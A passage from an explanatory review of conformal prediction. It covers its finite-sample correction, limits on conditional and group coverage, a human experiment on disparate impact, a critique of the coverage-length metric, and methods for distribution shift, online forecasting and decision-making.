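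The split procedure with the same score differs from this naive method only in the rank it uses. With n held-out cases, that correction is of order 1/n, which is usually small beside the variation in coverage from one held-out group to another, of order 1/√n. Cherian adds that, when the scores vary continuously, no way of estimating the threshold can make this variation shrink faster. With 10,000 held-out cases and α = 0.1, the correction is a hundredth of a percentage point and the variation is about a third of a point.

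The correction matters a good deal when there are few cases and the target error rate is very low. With 100 cases and a 1% target, the naive method uses the 99th smallest error and misses an average of 2 in 101 new cases, almost twice the target. The conformal method uses the largest error and misses an average of 1 in 101. The correction halves the average miss rate, a reduction about as large as the miss rate's standard deviation.

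Advocates don't dispute this arithmetic. Angelopoulos, explaining the procedure to Hullman's readers in 2021, called the correction "usually tiny". People still disagree about which part of the method deserves the credit, and Cherian gives it to the held-out data and the score. Machine-learning engineers were already using held-out cases to estimate a model's average error. Conformal prediction uses them to estimate a quantile of the error, which turns the hard problem of finding a prediction set into the easy one of finding a threshold. Cherian considers this obvious in hindsight but extraordinarily productive. His view of the score is supported by an example from Candès (2022), in which conformalized quantile regression shortened the average interval by a quarter, from 2.91 to 2.18, while coverage stayed at about 91%.

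This reply both helps and hurts Recht's case. If Cherian is right, the exactness that conformal researchers advertise hardly matters with a large calibration set. But the risk of drawing an unlucky calibration set also shrinks as the set grows. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that split methods come near the intended coverage with high probability, given the calibration data the user actually has.

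The danger remains where labelled cases are scarce, as they often are in medicine. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of a guarantee that averages over calibration sets. It favours one that holds for the particular set in use, but warns that either can mean little in practice. The stronger guarantee requires wider prediction intervals. With 100 calibration cases, the 91st smallest error is a high enough threshold for at least 90% coverage on average, but a user who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage has to use the 96th.

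### Why it took two decades

The guarantee and the data split both predate the method's rise around 2019 to 2021. The split version, which takes less computation, existed by 2002, and in 2007 Shafer and Vovk were already telling readers that the method worked with any model. Properties that stayed the same for nearly two decades can't by themselves explain the rise, though they could have mattered more once something else changed. There are several candidates for that change, but no one seems to have measured their effects, so the case for each rests on dates and recollections.

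Neural networks are the obvious explanation for the spread of conformal prediction. As Candès says, their training errors are especially misleading, and they came into wide use in the years before the rise. Another possible reason, though this is conjecture, is that large networks usually come with large labelled datasets, and setting aside 1,000 cases for calibration is much easier with 50,000 labels than with 2,000. But networks dominated image recognition by the mid-2010s, so this account must also explain a delay of several years. It also can't explain why the Carnegie Mellon statisticians took up the method in 2011, since they applied it to classical statistical problems.

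Interest in uncertainty was growing across machine learning, and conformal prediction may have spread simply because it was available when many people started looking for such a method. At the July 2021 workshop on distribution-free methods, Hullman heard Michael Jordan say that uncertainty had long been a niche topic in the field but that this might be changing. IBM had released a toolkit for uncertainty a couple of months earlier. An organiser of a separate workshop, on uncertainty in deep learning, commented that it was in its third edition and had more than 100 posters.

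Another explanation is that the early accounts were hard to read. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, calls the 2005 book "brilliant and important, but badly-written" in his online notebook on the subject. He started the notebook in July 2022, partly to make himself understand the method well enough to teach it in his data-mining course, although he had read the book more than a decade earlier and several of his colleagues were leading researchers on the method. If he still felt he needed to study it, other people's slowness is easier to understand. A reader who had followed the method for years told Hullman that he blamed its slow uptake on excessive mathematical detail and found the term "p-value" confusing.

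The 2021 tutorial was easier to follow, but it came out in the same month as the workshop, too late to have started the rise. Angelopoulos wrote in a comment under Hullman's post that many hundreds of people submitted work to the workshop or attended it, and that he had not known so many were interested. Most of them must have become interested before they could have read the tutorial. The tutorial may well have brought in many of the people who came later.

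Clear writing didn't remove every obstacle either. Hullman had read the tutorial when she wrote her 2021 post, but the method first struck her as "almost too good to be true". She found it least intuitive that the score had to meet no formal requirements. She was used to thinking of uncertainty as something that depends on what a model has learned, but this guarantee held even for a model that had learned nothing. She worked out that the usefulness of the sets depends heavily on the score, which made the enthusiasm for the method seem a little odd to her. Some of the delay may have been due to similar disbelief among people who understood the claim.

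One of Hullman's readers asked why conventional statistics hadn't produced the method. Hullman offered what she labelled as speculation, that statisticians had cared less about accurate predictions than about the parameters of their models. The work on tolerance intervals in the 1940s suggests that statisticians had some of the ideas but little reason to apply them to a black-box predictor.

Support from well-known statistics departments only partly fits the dates. Wasserman and Lei's first paper came out eight years before the rise began, so prominent backing was not enough by itself. The later group around Barber and Candès published much of its work in 2019 and 2020, just as interest was picking up. But prominent researchers also tend to move into subjects that already look promising, so their arrival could be partly an effect of the growing interest. Software is a weaker explanation.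 *Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction* (2025), a practical guide, reports that there were few tools when its author began an early draft. But anyone could have programmed the basic procedure in an afternoon, and package developers usually respond to demand.

The account that best fits these dates is that neural networks and a wider concern with uncertainty created the demand, statisticians made the method respectable to people who had never read the European work, and the tutorial brought in newcomers from 2021. One way to test this conjecture would be to count early papers by type of model and by the sources they cite.

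### Where the positions part

All sides accept that the standard guarantee holds only on average. Advocates expect better methods to bring coverage closer to the intended level for particular groups and inputs, while Recht thinks an average guarantee is often of little use to the person making a decision. Coverage for particular inputs is also difficult to measure, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls evaluating it "a key missing piece" for practical use.

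Recht, Cherian and Hullman agree that the theorem no longer applies when new cases differ from the calibration cases, but they disagree about how serious this is. Recht thinks such differences are the normal result of acting on predictions. Cherian points to methods that estimate the threshold under changing conditions and are already used for causal inference and time series. Hullman suspects that the value of prediction sets depends on how well coverage holds up under realistic changes, which has to be tested by experiment.

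Experiments could also help settle the dispute over whether prediction sets improve decisions. Recht expects that a single prediction, with a chance to correct it, would serve nearly as well as a prediction set. Hullman wants to know whether people make better decisions with conformal sets than with a plain list of the model's top guesses.

Open-ended outputs raise a problem that hardly came up in the original exchange. A prediction set requires a list or scale of possible answers, and nobody can list a chatbot's possible replies. Hullman noted in 2024 that researchers were increasingly using conformal methods to control the factuality or toxicity of language-model output. Shalizi wonders whether the method could at least indicate to users how confident to be in a generated text, even if it can't eliminate errors.

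## Whether a guarantee on average protects the individual case

Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the right answer 95% of the time for nine-tenths of its patients, but only 45% of the time for the remaining tenth. Average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This satisfies the theorem's 90% guarantee, even though the sets miss the right answer more than half the time for one patient in ten.

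Misses can also be concentrated in the single-label sets, as in the earlier example of 1,000 images. When there are only two possible labels, a set with both can't miss, so nearly all misses fall in single-label sets. Suppose the procedure returns both "benign" and "malignant" for 40% of scans and one label for the other 60%. At 90% coverage, 10% of all scans are misses, so one in six of the single labels is wrong. Doctors are also most likely to act on single-label sets.

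In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) imagines a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the figure. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a doctor's forecasts have 95% coverage overall but 0% for patients under 25. This is possible as long as those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

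### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

The obvious remedy is to require conditional coverage at every input, which means that among patients with exactly the same recorded features, the set should contain the truth at least 90% of the time. This is still an average over everyone who would have the same record, but it would rule out neglecting a tenth of patients, as in the hospital example.

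Lei and Wasserman proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can produce useful prediction sets that are guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least 1−α for each individual input. Vovk gave a version of their result for both regression and classification. The theorem concerns methods whose guarantee holds for every possible distribution, using a finite number of independent cases. It applies to inputs whose exact values have zero probability of occurring, which is normal when the features include a measurement on a continuous scale. For almost all such inputs, the prediction set for a numerical answer must be infinitely long with probability at least 1−α. In classification, the set must include each label with probability at least 1−α. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the set therefore contains at least 900 labels on average.

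The reason is that any single input may be too rare to learn from. Take one patient, and imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that people with nearly identical features have outcomes 1,000 units higher. If only one person in a million is that similar, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a 99.9% chance of including none of them. The two worlds therefore almost always produce the same data, and the method returns the same set for our patient in both. But the guarantee of 90% coverage for this patient must hold in the second world too, so the set must contain the much higher value nearly 90% of the time. The same argument works for any other distant value, and the group of similar people can be arbitrarily small. A method whose guarantee holds in every such world must therefore include almost every possible value in its set.

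Barber and colleagues describe a method that guarantees coverage for each individual case. It ignores the data and returns the set of all possible answers with probability 1−α, and an empty set otherwise. With α = 0.1, every patient's set has exactly a 90% chance of containing the correct answer, but it gives no information about what that answer is.

A user can avoid the theorem's limit in two ways. If inputs recur, as they would if the only features were sex and blood group, the user can calibrate on exact repeats of each one. The user can also assume something about the data. Vovk mentions that useful sets with conditional coverage exist for the standard linear model with bell-curve errors, and Barber and colleagues cite many methods that approach conditional coverage in large samples if outcomes change smoothly with the inputs. Both options give up part of the generality that made conformal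 prediction attractive.

### Large groups are almost as hard

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 1−αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means 99.5% coverage. Then 0.5% of patients are missed, so even if every miss fell in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate would be 5%.

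They proved that when exact inputs never recur, no distribution-free method can do meaningfully better than the crude solution. Any such method's intervals must be at least as long, on average, as the shortest that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve with the crude solution, or with a variant that usually returns even longer intervals and otherwise returns nothing. When no two patients have identical features, a finite dataset can't rule out that some pattern in the features identifies exactly the patients the method misses, and those patients could all belong to one group.

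How much wider the intervals become depends on how the errors are distributed. Barber and colleagues call such intervals extremely wide in general, but if the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, a 99.5% interval is only about 43% wider than a 95% one. With the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, it is ten times as wide. The crude solution also needs at least 199 calibration cases to return a finite interval.

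The outlook is better if the user cares only about certain groups, such as patients similar to a given one. Barber and colleagues' method finds a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the patient and uses the highest. They measure the variety of the groups by their VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If this is small compared with δn/(log n)², the method's intervals are close to the best of their type. If the groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n+2 points, restricting the groups gains nothing. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) object in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that the method can take too much computation and give coverage far above the target.

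### What the partial remedies cost

If the hospital can identify its neglected group in advance, it can give that group its own threshold. This is the Mondrian method that chemists used to protect active compounds. Vovk shows that coverage is then at least 1−α within each category, whether the categories depend on the input, the label or both. But each threshold is based on fewer cases. If the hospital divides 1,000 calibration cases equally among 20 groups, each group has 50. The standard deviation of a group's coverage from one calibration set to another is then 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single threshold based on all 1,000 cases. The groups also can't overlap. To protect patients with any of ten yes-or-no characteristics, the hospital would have to calibrate all 1,024 combinations separately.

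Often nobody knows in advance which patients will be hard to predict. Conformalized quantile regression estimates this from the inputs, using a model that predicts a separate range for each patient. If the range runs from low to high, the score of a true value y is the larger of low − y and y − high. If the model predicts a stay of 3 to 5 days for one patient and 2 to 20 days for another, a threshold of one day widens the intervals to 2 to 6 days and 1 to 21 days.

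The widths therefore differ between patients, but the correction is the same for everyone. If the model's ranges are right for most patients but a week too short for a rare group, few calibration cases reveal the mistake, so the correction stays small and the group remains badly covered. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, describe such intervals as "locally adaptive and marginally valid". They prove that the intervals are efficient in large samples, but only under additional assumptions. Hard cases have no guarantee of their own, and their protection depends on how accurate the quantile model is for them.

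Gibbs and colleagues take a different approach, based on reweighting the population. One reweighting might count patients over 80 ten times, and another might leave out everyone who doesn't smoke. Coverage is exactly 1−α at every input if, and only if,

E[f(X) × (1{covered} − (1−α))] = 0 for every weighting f,

where X is the input and 1{covered} is 1 when the set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. Since no method can usefully satisfy this for every f, they let the user choose a class of weightings. If the class contains only equal weights, the condition reduces to average coverage. If it has a weight for each of several groups, coverage holds within each group, even when the groups overlap. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this as a partial way round the impossibility result.

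The method replaces the single threshold with a function of the input, fitted by quantile regression. With α = 0.1, the regression penalizes each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold nine times as heavily as each unit by which a score falls below it. The single threshold with the lowest total penalty therefore has about nine scores below it for every one above. If the function has an adjustable term for each group, the same balance must hold within each group, because otherwise changing that group's term would lower the total penalty. The method includes the new case in the fit, trying each possible score for it in turn, for the same reason that the split procedure counts n+1 cases.

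For independent cases, this gives each group coverage of at least 1−α. If the scores vary continuously, coverage is also at most

1−α + d/((n+1)p),

where d is the number of groups and p is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the excess is at most two points. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so it no longer rules out sets that are much too wide. A randomised version gives exact coverage, but it can return different sets for two identical patients. Groups outside the chosen class have no guarantee.

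Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on data about violent crime in different communities, with 650 for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They asked for 90% coverage under weightings proportional to the share of residents who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. Over 200 random divisions of the data, the ordinary split procedure reached 90% only on average across all communities, while the new method also reached it under each of the four weightings. The new method also improved coverage in the communities where each racial group was most heavily represented, although the researchers had not specified those communities as groups. The method can estimate its coverage error for weightings outside the exact guarantee, and these estimates indicated that coverage was too low in older communities and too high in those with high median incomes.

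This guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. For a single threshold, the Beta distribution already shows how much coverage varies between such sets. Duchi derives a bound for groups that holds with high probability for the calibration set in use. It applies to ordinary quantile regression, which leaves the new case out of the fit. The possible shortfall in coverage grows with the number of groups and shrinks as a group's number of calibration cases increases. For a group with 10% of the population, 20 groups, 10,000 cases and α = 0.1, the main terms add up to about 32 percentage points, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Actual coverage may be much better, but the bound gives a user with 10,000 cases little reassurance.

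Duchi also shows that no method can make the worst-case error shrink at a faster rate as data accumulate. But methods with the same rate can still perform quite differently at a particular sample size. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably short of its target with five to ten adjustable terms per 100 calibration cases, while their own method stayed close to the target. Duchi agrees that their method appears to give better coverage but requires more computation.

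### Equal coverage can make help less equal

Some researchers treat equal coverage across groups, such as men and women, as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people use sets that meet this standard. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 600 paid volunteers online, 200 for each of three tasks. In the first task, volunteers saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a biography and chose from ten occupations, and in the third, they heard an actor speak and chose from eight emotions.

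In each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions. The control participants had no help. The others saw sets with 90% coverage on average, Mondrian sets with 90% coverage in every group, or "average-k" sets, which come from a non-conformal method that fixes the average number of labels. The researchers tuned the average-k sets to about 90% coverage too. The groups were four age categories (including "unknown") for the people in the photographs, and two genders for the people in the biographies and recordings. Each participant answered 50 questions after a practice round, giving 30,000 answers in all.

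Cresswell and colleagues measured how much the sets helped with each group by dividing the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without them. They then measured inequality by dividing the largest of these odds ratios by the smallest, which gives 1 if the sets helped with every group equally.

| Task | Type of set | Coverage gap between groups | Gap in average set size | Inequality of help |
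|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average coverage | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Average coverage | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
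| Recordings | Average coverage | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equal coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |
| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, sets with equal coverage for each group helped the groups less equally than sets with average coverage did. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to length, because a group for which the model is less accurate needs longer sets to reach 90% coverage, and long sets help people less than short ones. With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for those of older people, although the fall was not statistically significant.

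The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If equalising coverage had no effect, three results would still agree in direction one time in four, and the researchers present the inequality measure as a descriptive statistic, not a formal test. They recommend equalising set sizes instead, because unequal benefits were much more closely associated with differences in set size than with differences in coverage. The biographies don't fit that advice well, because the average-k sets were almost the same average size for men and women but helped them as unequally as the equal-coverage sets did.

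### A shorter interval can be a worse one

When conformal methods have the same coverage, researchers usually prefer the one with the shorter average interval. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can win this comparison through a change that makes it less useful. In the paper's example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, tells every patient "0 to 4 years" and is right 60% of the time. Another, Bob, tells a random three-quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". He is also right 60% of the time, since 0.75 × 80% = 60%, and his average interval is 3.75 years, shorter than Alice's 4. Bob therefore wins the comparison, even though he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once.

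The same trick works on top of any conformal method. It returns an empty set, or a single point, with probability 1−p, and raises coverage for the remaining cases to (1−α)/p. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.96, the remaining 96% of cases get intervals with 93.75% coverage. The average length falls whenever these intervals grow by a smaller proportion than their coverage does. For example, Bob's longer interval has a third more coverage than Alice's but is only a quarter longer.

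Min and colleagues tried the trick at 90% coverage on ten regression datasets, after adding a bias to the labels to imitate a badly fitting model. It shortened the average interval on nine of them, by up to about 5%. They also prove that the trick makes intervals longer when the scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The reduction is much smaller than the quarter by which conformalized quantile regression shortened intervals in Candès's example, so the trick alone is unlikely to explain gains of that size, but small improvements in average length deserve more suspicion.

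Conditional coverage does not protect against the trick. If the original method has 90% coverage at every input, so does the altered one, because the random choice ignores the patient's features. Min and colleagues therefore propose a further check, which measures how much the interval's length varies when the method runs repeatedly on the same case with the same calibration data. The ordinary split procedure scores zero, and the trick scores well above zero. But the check detects only random variation, so a doctor who gave "0 years" to every patient whose record number ended in certain digits would pass it, with the same average length and coverage as Bob.

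### How far the critics are right

Recht is right that the guarantee doesn't apply to the particular patient, and the impossibility theorems show that a better distribution-free method, conformal or not, won't fix this. Anyone who offers a patient a useful personal 90% interval is assuming something about the data that may be wrong for that patient.

This matters less in practice when the user can identify the vulnerable groups and has enough labelled cases from each. The hospital with 45% coverage for a tenth of its patients could correct the problem with a few hundred labelled cases from that group, if it knew who they were. For a very rare disease, or a group that nobody thought to record, it may have only the average guarantee.

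In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, the standard repair for unequal coverage was accompanied by less equal help, which is a harder problem for the method's defenders. Together with Bob's intervals, this result supports Recht's objection to judging methods by coverage alone, and shows that also considering average length is not enough. In 22 of the 24 combinations of group and type of set, the estimated odds of a correct answer were higher with a set than with no help, though not all of these gains were statistically significant. No participants saw only the model's best guess, so the experiment doesn't test Recht's view that a single prediction would serve nearly as well as a set.

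## Whether the guarantee holds when conditions change: evidence from forecasting

A forecaster who sets a threshold from last year's errors and applies it this year assumes that the old and new errors were equally likely to come in any order. Time series rarely satisfy this assumption. Suppose last year's errors in forecasting electricity demand followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The 90% threshold is then about 16.4 megawatts. If a heatwave raises the standard deviation to 15 megawatts and the forecaster keeps the same threshold, the intervals will be as wide as before but will cover only about 73% of outcomes.

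An experiment in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) used two and a half years of data on electricity transfers between two states. With a 90% target, the ordinary unweighted method covered too few of the true values for a long stretch in the middle of the period and then recovered. When the researchers shuffled the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, so changes in the data over time had caused the shortfall.

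One remedy is to count recent cases more heavily when setting the threshold. Two weighted versions came close to 90% coverage on the unshuffled data. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that how much an old case can reduce coverage depends on its weight multiplied by how much its distribution differs from that of the new case, so even a very different case can't reduce coverage much if its weight is small. But weighting also shrinks the effective sample, whose size is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If each day counts 1% less than the day after it, even an endless record is equivalent to only about 199 equally weighted days. The forecaster also has to guess how fast to discount the past, because nobody can observe how much the distributions differ.

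### When only the inputs change

Less guesswork is needed under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration case according to how common its inputs are in the new data relative to the old data.

Suppose a forecaster calibrates a wind-power model on 800 calm days and 200 stormy ones, then moves it to a site where half the days are stormy. To match the new site, each calm day gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each stormy day a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The forecaster sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until they reach 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new day, which the method places above every known error because the new error could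 be any size. Coverage at the new site is then at least 90% on average, provided that stormy days there produce the same kinds of errors as stormy days at the old site. The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 days to 640. Weighting would not work if the old site had never had a storm, because there would be no stormy days to weight.

The ratio is rarely known, but the forecaster can estimate it without waiting for outcomes, for example by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the odds are four to one and the input gets a weight of 4, though only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

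Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by wing sections in NASA experiments. In each of 5,000 random splits, they created an artificial shift by sampling test cases with certain feature values more often. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by a ratio estimated with either logistic regression or a random forest raised it to 91.0%. The conditions were favourable, since there were only five features, the relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same by design, and the shift had the form that logistic regression assumes. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, entirely because the effective sample was smaller.

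Large ratios are a problem when the user wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighting the standard tool for this kind of shift, but gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though that region contains less than a thousandth of the old inputs.

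### Learning from each miss

Weighting by inputs doesn't help when the relation itself changes, for instance when a financial crisis makes recent prices a worse guide to tomorrow's. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that requires no knowledge of the shift. It does require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. The target error rate α stays fixed, while a working error rate α(t) changes after every outcome:

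α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. Here are a few steps with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05:

| Day | Working error rate | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th percentile of past errors | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5th percentile | Miss |
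| 3 | 0.060 | 94th percentile | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5th percentile | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | None (infinite interval) | Hit |
| 6 | −0.025 | None (infinite interval) | Hit |

Three misses in a row push the working rate below zero, where the method returns every possible value. Six hits bring it back to zero. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, ten times smaller, so a single miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.0955. With either step size, nine hits cancel one miss, the proportion that 90% coverage requires.

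The same mechanism gives a guarantee. When the working rate is below zero, the infinite interval can't miss, so the rate can only rise. When it is above one, the empty set always misses, so the rate can only fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Its total movement since the start equals γ times the difference between the intended and actual number of misses, so this difference can't grow without limit either. After T steps,

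|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent picks to defeat the method. But the limit can be very loose for a long time. With γ = 0.005 and a starting rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 daily forecasts, or about four years of stock trading, coverage could still be 18 points away from the target. Guaranteeing coverage within one point of the target takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 72 years of trading days. Raising γ to 0.05 lowers the limit to 19/T but makes the intervals as jumpy as those in the table.

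### Markets and election night

In practice the method does much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of stocks with a standard financial model, which they refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. The baseline also recalculated its threshold from the latest 1,250 errors but kept its error-rate setting at 0.1. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each forecast independently had a 90% chance of success. The baseline's coverage strayed much further, and it failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès highlight four of the 12 stocks they tested, which they chose because the baseline clearly failed on them, so these four exaggerate the typical gain. But the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

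These results depended on the score, which divided each error by the predicted volatility. With the plain error as the score, even the adaptive method's coverage swung widely around 90%, because errors are much larger in turbulent periods and a small step adjusts too slowly. A larger step only partly reduced the swings.

Gibbs and Candès also tested the method on the 2020 American presidential election, for which the *Washington Post* had used conformalized quantile regression on election night. Early results are unrepresentative because eastern counties report before western ones and small rural counties tend to report before large cities. They replicated the core of the newspaper's method to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties from demographic data, ordering the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed error rate, coverage fell well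 below 90% when the predictions moved from one time zone to the next. With the adaptive version, coverage stayed at about 90% throughout.

This experiment shows how a realistic ordering of counties can make a fixed threshold unreliable, but it doesn't measure how accurate the newspaper's own intervals were that night. It also reveals each county's result before the method predicts the next, whereas real results arrive in batches. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem.

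### Useless forecasts with perfect coverage

Barber and colleagues' method, which ignores the data and chooses at random between returning every possible outcome and returning none, also satisfies a long-run guarantee. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a version that follows a fixed schedule instead, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a version as a baseline. The baseline's coverage is exactly on target at the end of every cycle.

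The adaptive update becomes almost the same thing if the step is large enough. With γ = 10, one hit raises the working rate from 0.1 to 1.1. The next set is empty, so it must miss, and the miss lowers the rate to −7.9. Eight infinite intervals follow before the rate returns to 0.1. These forecasts are nearly worthless, yet the guaranteed bound on the coverage error is only 1.09/T, far tighter than with a sensible step. Users therefore can't rely on the bound to choose a step.

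The guarantee is weak because it must hold for every possible sequence of outcomes. If the next outcome may have nothing to do with the past, only the set of all possible values is sure to contain it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that this rules out the usual guarantee for each forecast, so these methods aim for the right average coverage over time. But *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that correct average coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time or informative prediction sets.

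Adjusting the threshold by a fixed amount also causes problems when conditions are stable, because the threshold keeps moving even after it has reached the right value. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that coverage at individual time steps can then keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. If the adjustments shrink over time, the threshold can settle at the right value, but it responds more slowly to a late change.

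Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much worse a forecaster's intervals must become when long-run coverage is enforced. Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution and gives 10,000 intervals that each have exactly a 90% chance of being right. The expected number of misses is 1,000, but the actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must always keep the number of misses within five of the expected number would often have to widen or narrow a good interval just to correct the count.

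They proved that if the permitted error in average coverage shrinks no faster than this natural variation, 1/√T, one method can respect the limit on every sequence and, on stable data, come within a constant factor of split conformal prediction's error in coverage at each step. Their method uses the ordinary split threshold and overrides it only when the tally would otherwise break the limit. If the permitted error shrinks faster than 1/√T, as it does with a fixed step, any method that meets the limit will have less accurate coverage at individual steps.

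### From forecasts to actions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same feedback directly to decisions, without constructing prediction sets. The decision-maker has a setting λ, with higher values for bolder actions, and an average loss ε that he or she is willing to accept. After each action the setting changes by

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)),

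where η is the step size. A large loss therefore makes the next action more cautious.

One of their simulations has a robot arm picking items off a conveyor belt. Here λ is the belt's speed, and at most 5% of grasps may fail. At full speed the arm attempts about ten items per step and fails on 20% of them. At a quarter of that speed it attempts about five and fails on 5%. The controller isn't given these figures, but in 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps it did as well on average as someone who knew them and chose the quarter speed from the start. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the 5% limit.

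The guarantee requires a setting that the user knows to be safe. More precisely, there must be a value λ(safe) and a number of steps K such that, if the setting stays at or below λ(safe) for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε whatever happens. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ(1) − λ(safe))/η + K)/t,

as long as t is at least K and the initial setting isn't more than one step below the safe one. A stopped conveyor belt drops nothing, so the factory has a safe setting. Prediction sets have one too, because the set of all answers never misses. A robot in a crowd may not, since people can walk into it even when it stands still.

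The main test simulated a robot crossing a busy area in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The sign of λ was reversed, so that higher values meant more caution. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest pedestrian.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | – | 8.6 s | Yes | 4.1 m | 0.16 m |
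| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 4.8 m | 0.79 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 3.3 m | 0.61 m |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | No | 3.8 m | 1.14 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 3.6 m | 1.27 m |
| Always cautious | – | Never arrives | No | 6.3 m | 2.27 m |

The controller was faster than the planner that used adaptive prediction sets because it ignored errors about pedestrians far from its path. But with the smallest of these step sizes, it hit someone even though its average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the two-metre target that the theorem covers. Even the planner that completely ignored people met that target. A loss that counted collisions would have been closer to the real aim of avoiding them, but the guarantee would then have allowed a small share of collisions. The evidence for the faster settings is also limited,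 since it comes from one video with one start and one goal.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

Recht's objection was that acting on predictions changes the data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) addresses one form of this problem, in which a model's predictions determine which data are collected next. A laboratory might calibrate a model on randomly chosen proteins and then let it select the next protein to test, favouring those it predicts will work best. The selected proteins won't resemble the calibration set, and each result influences later selections.

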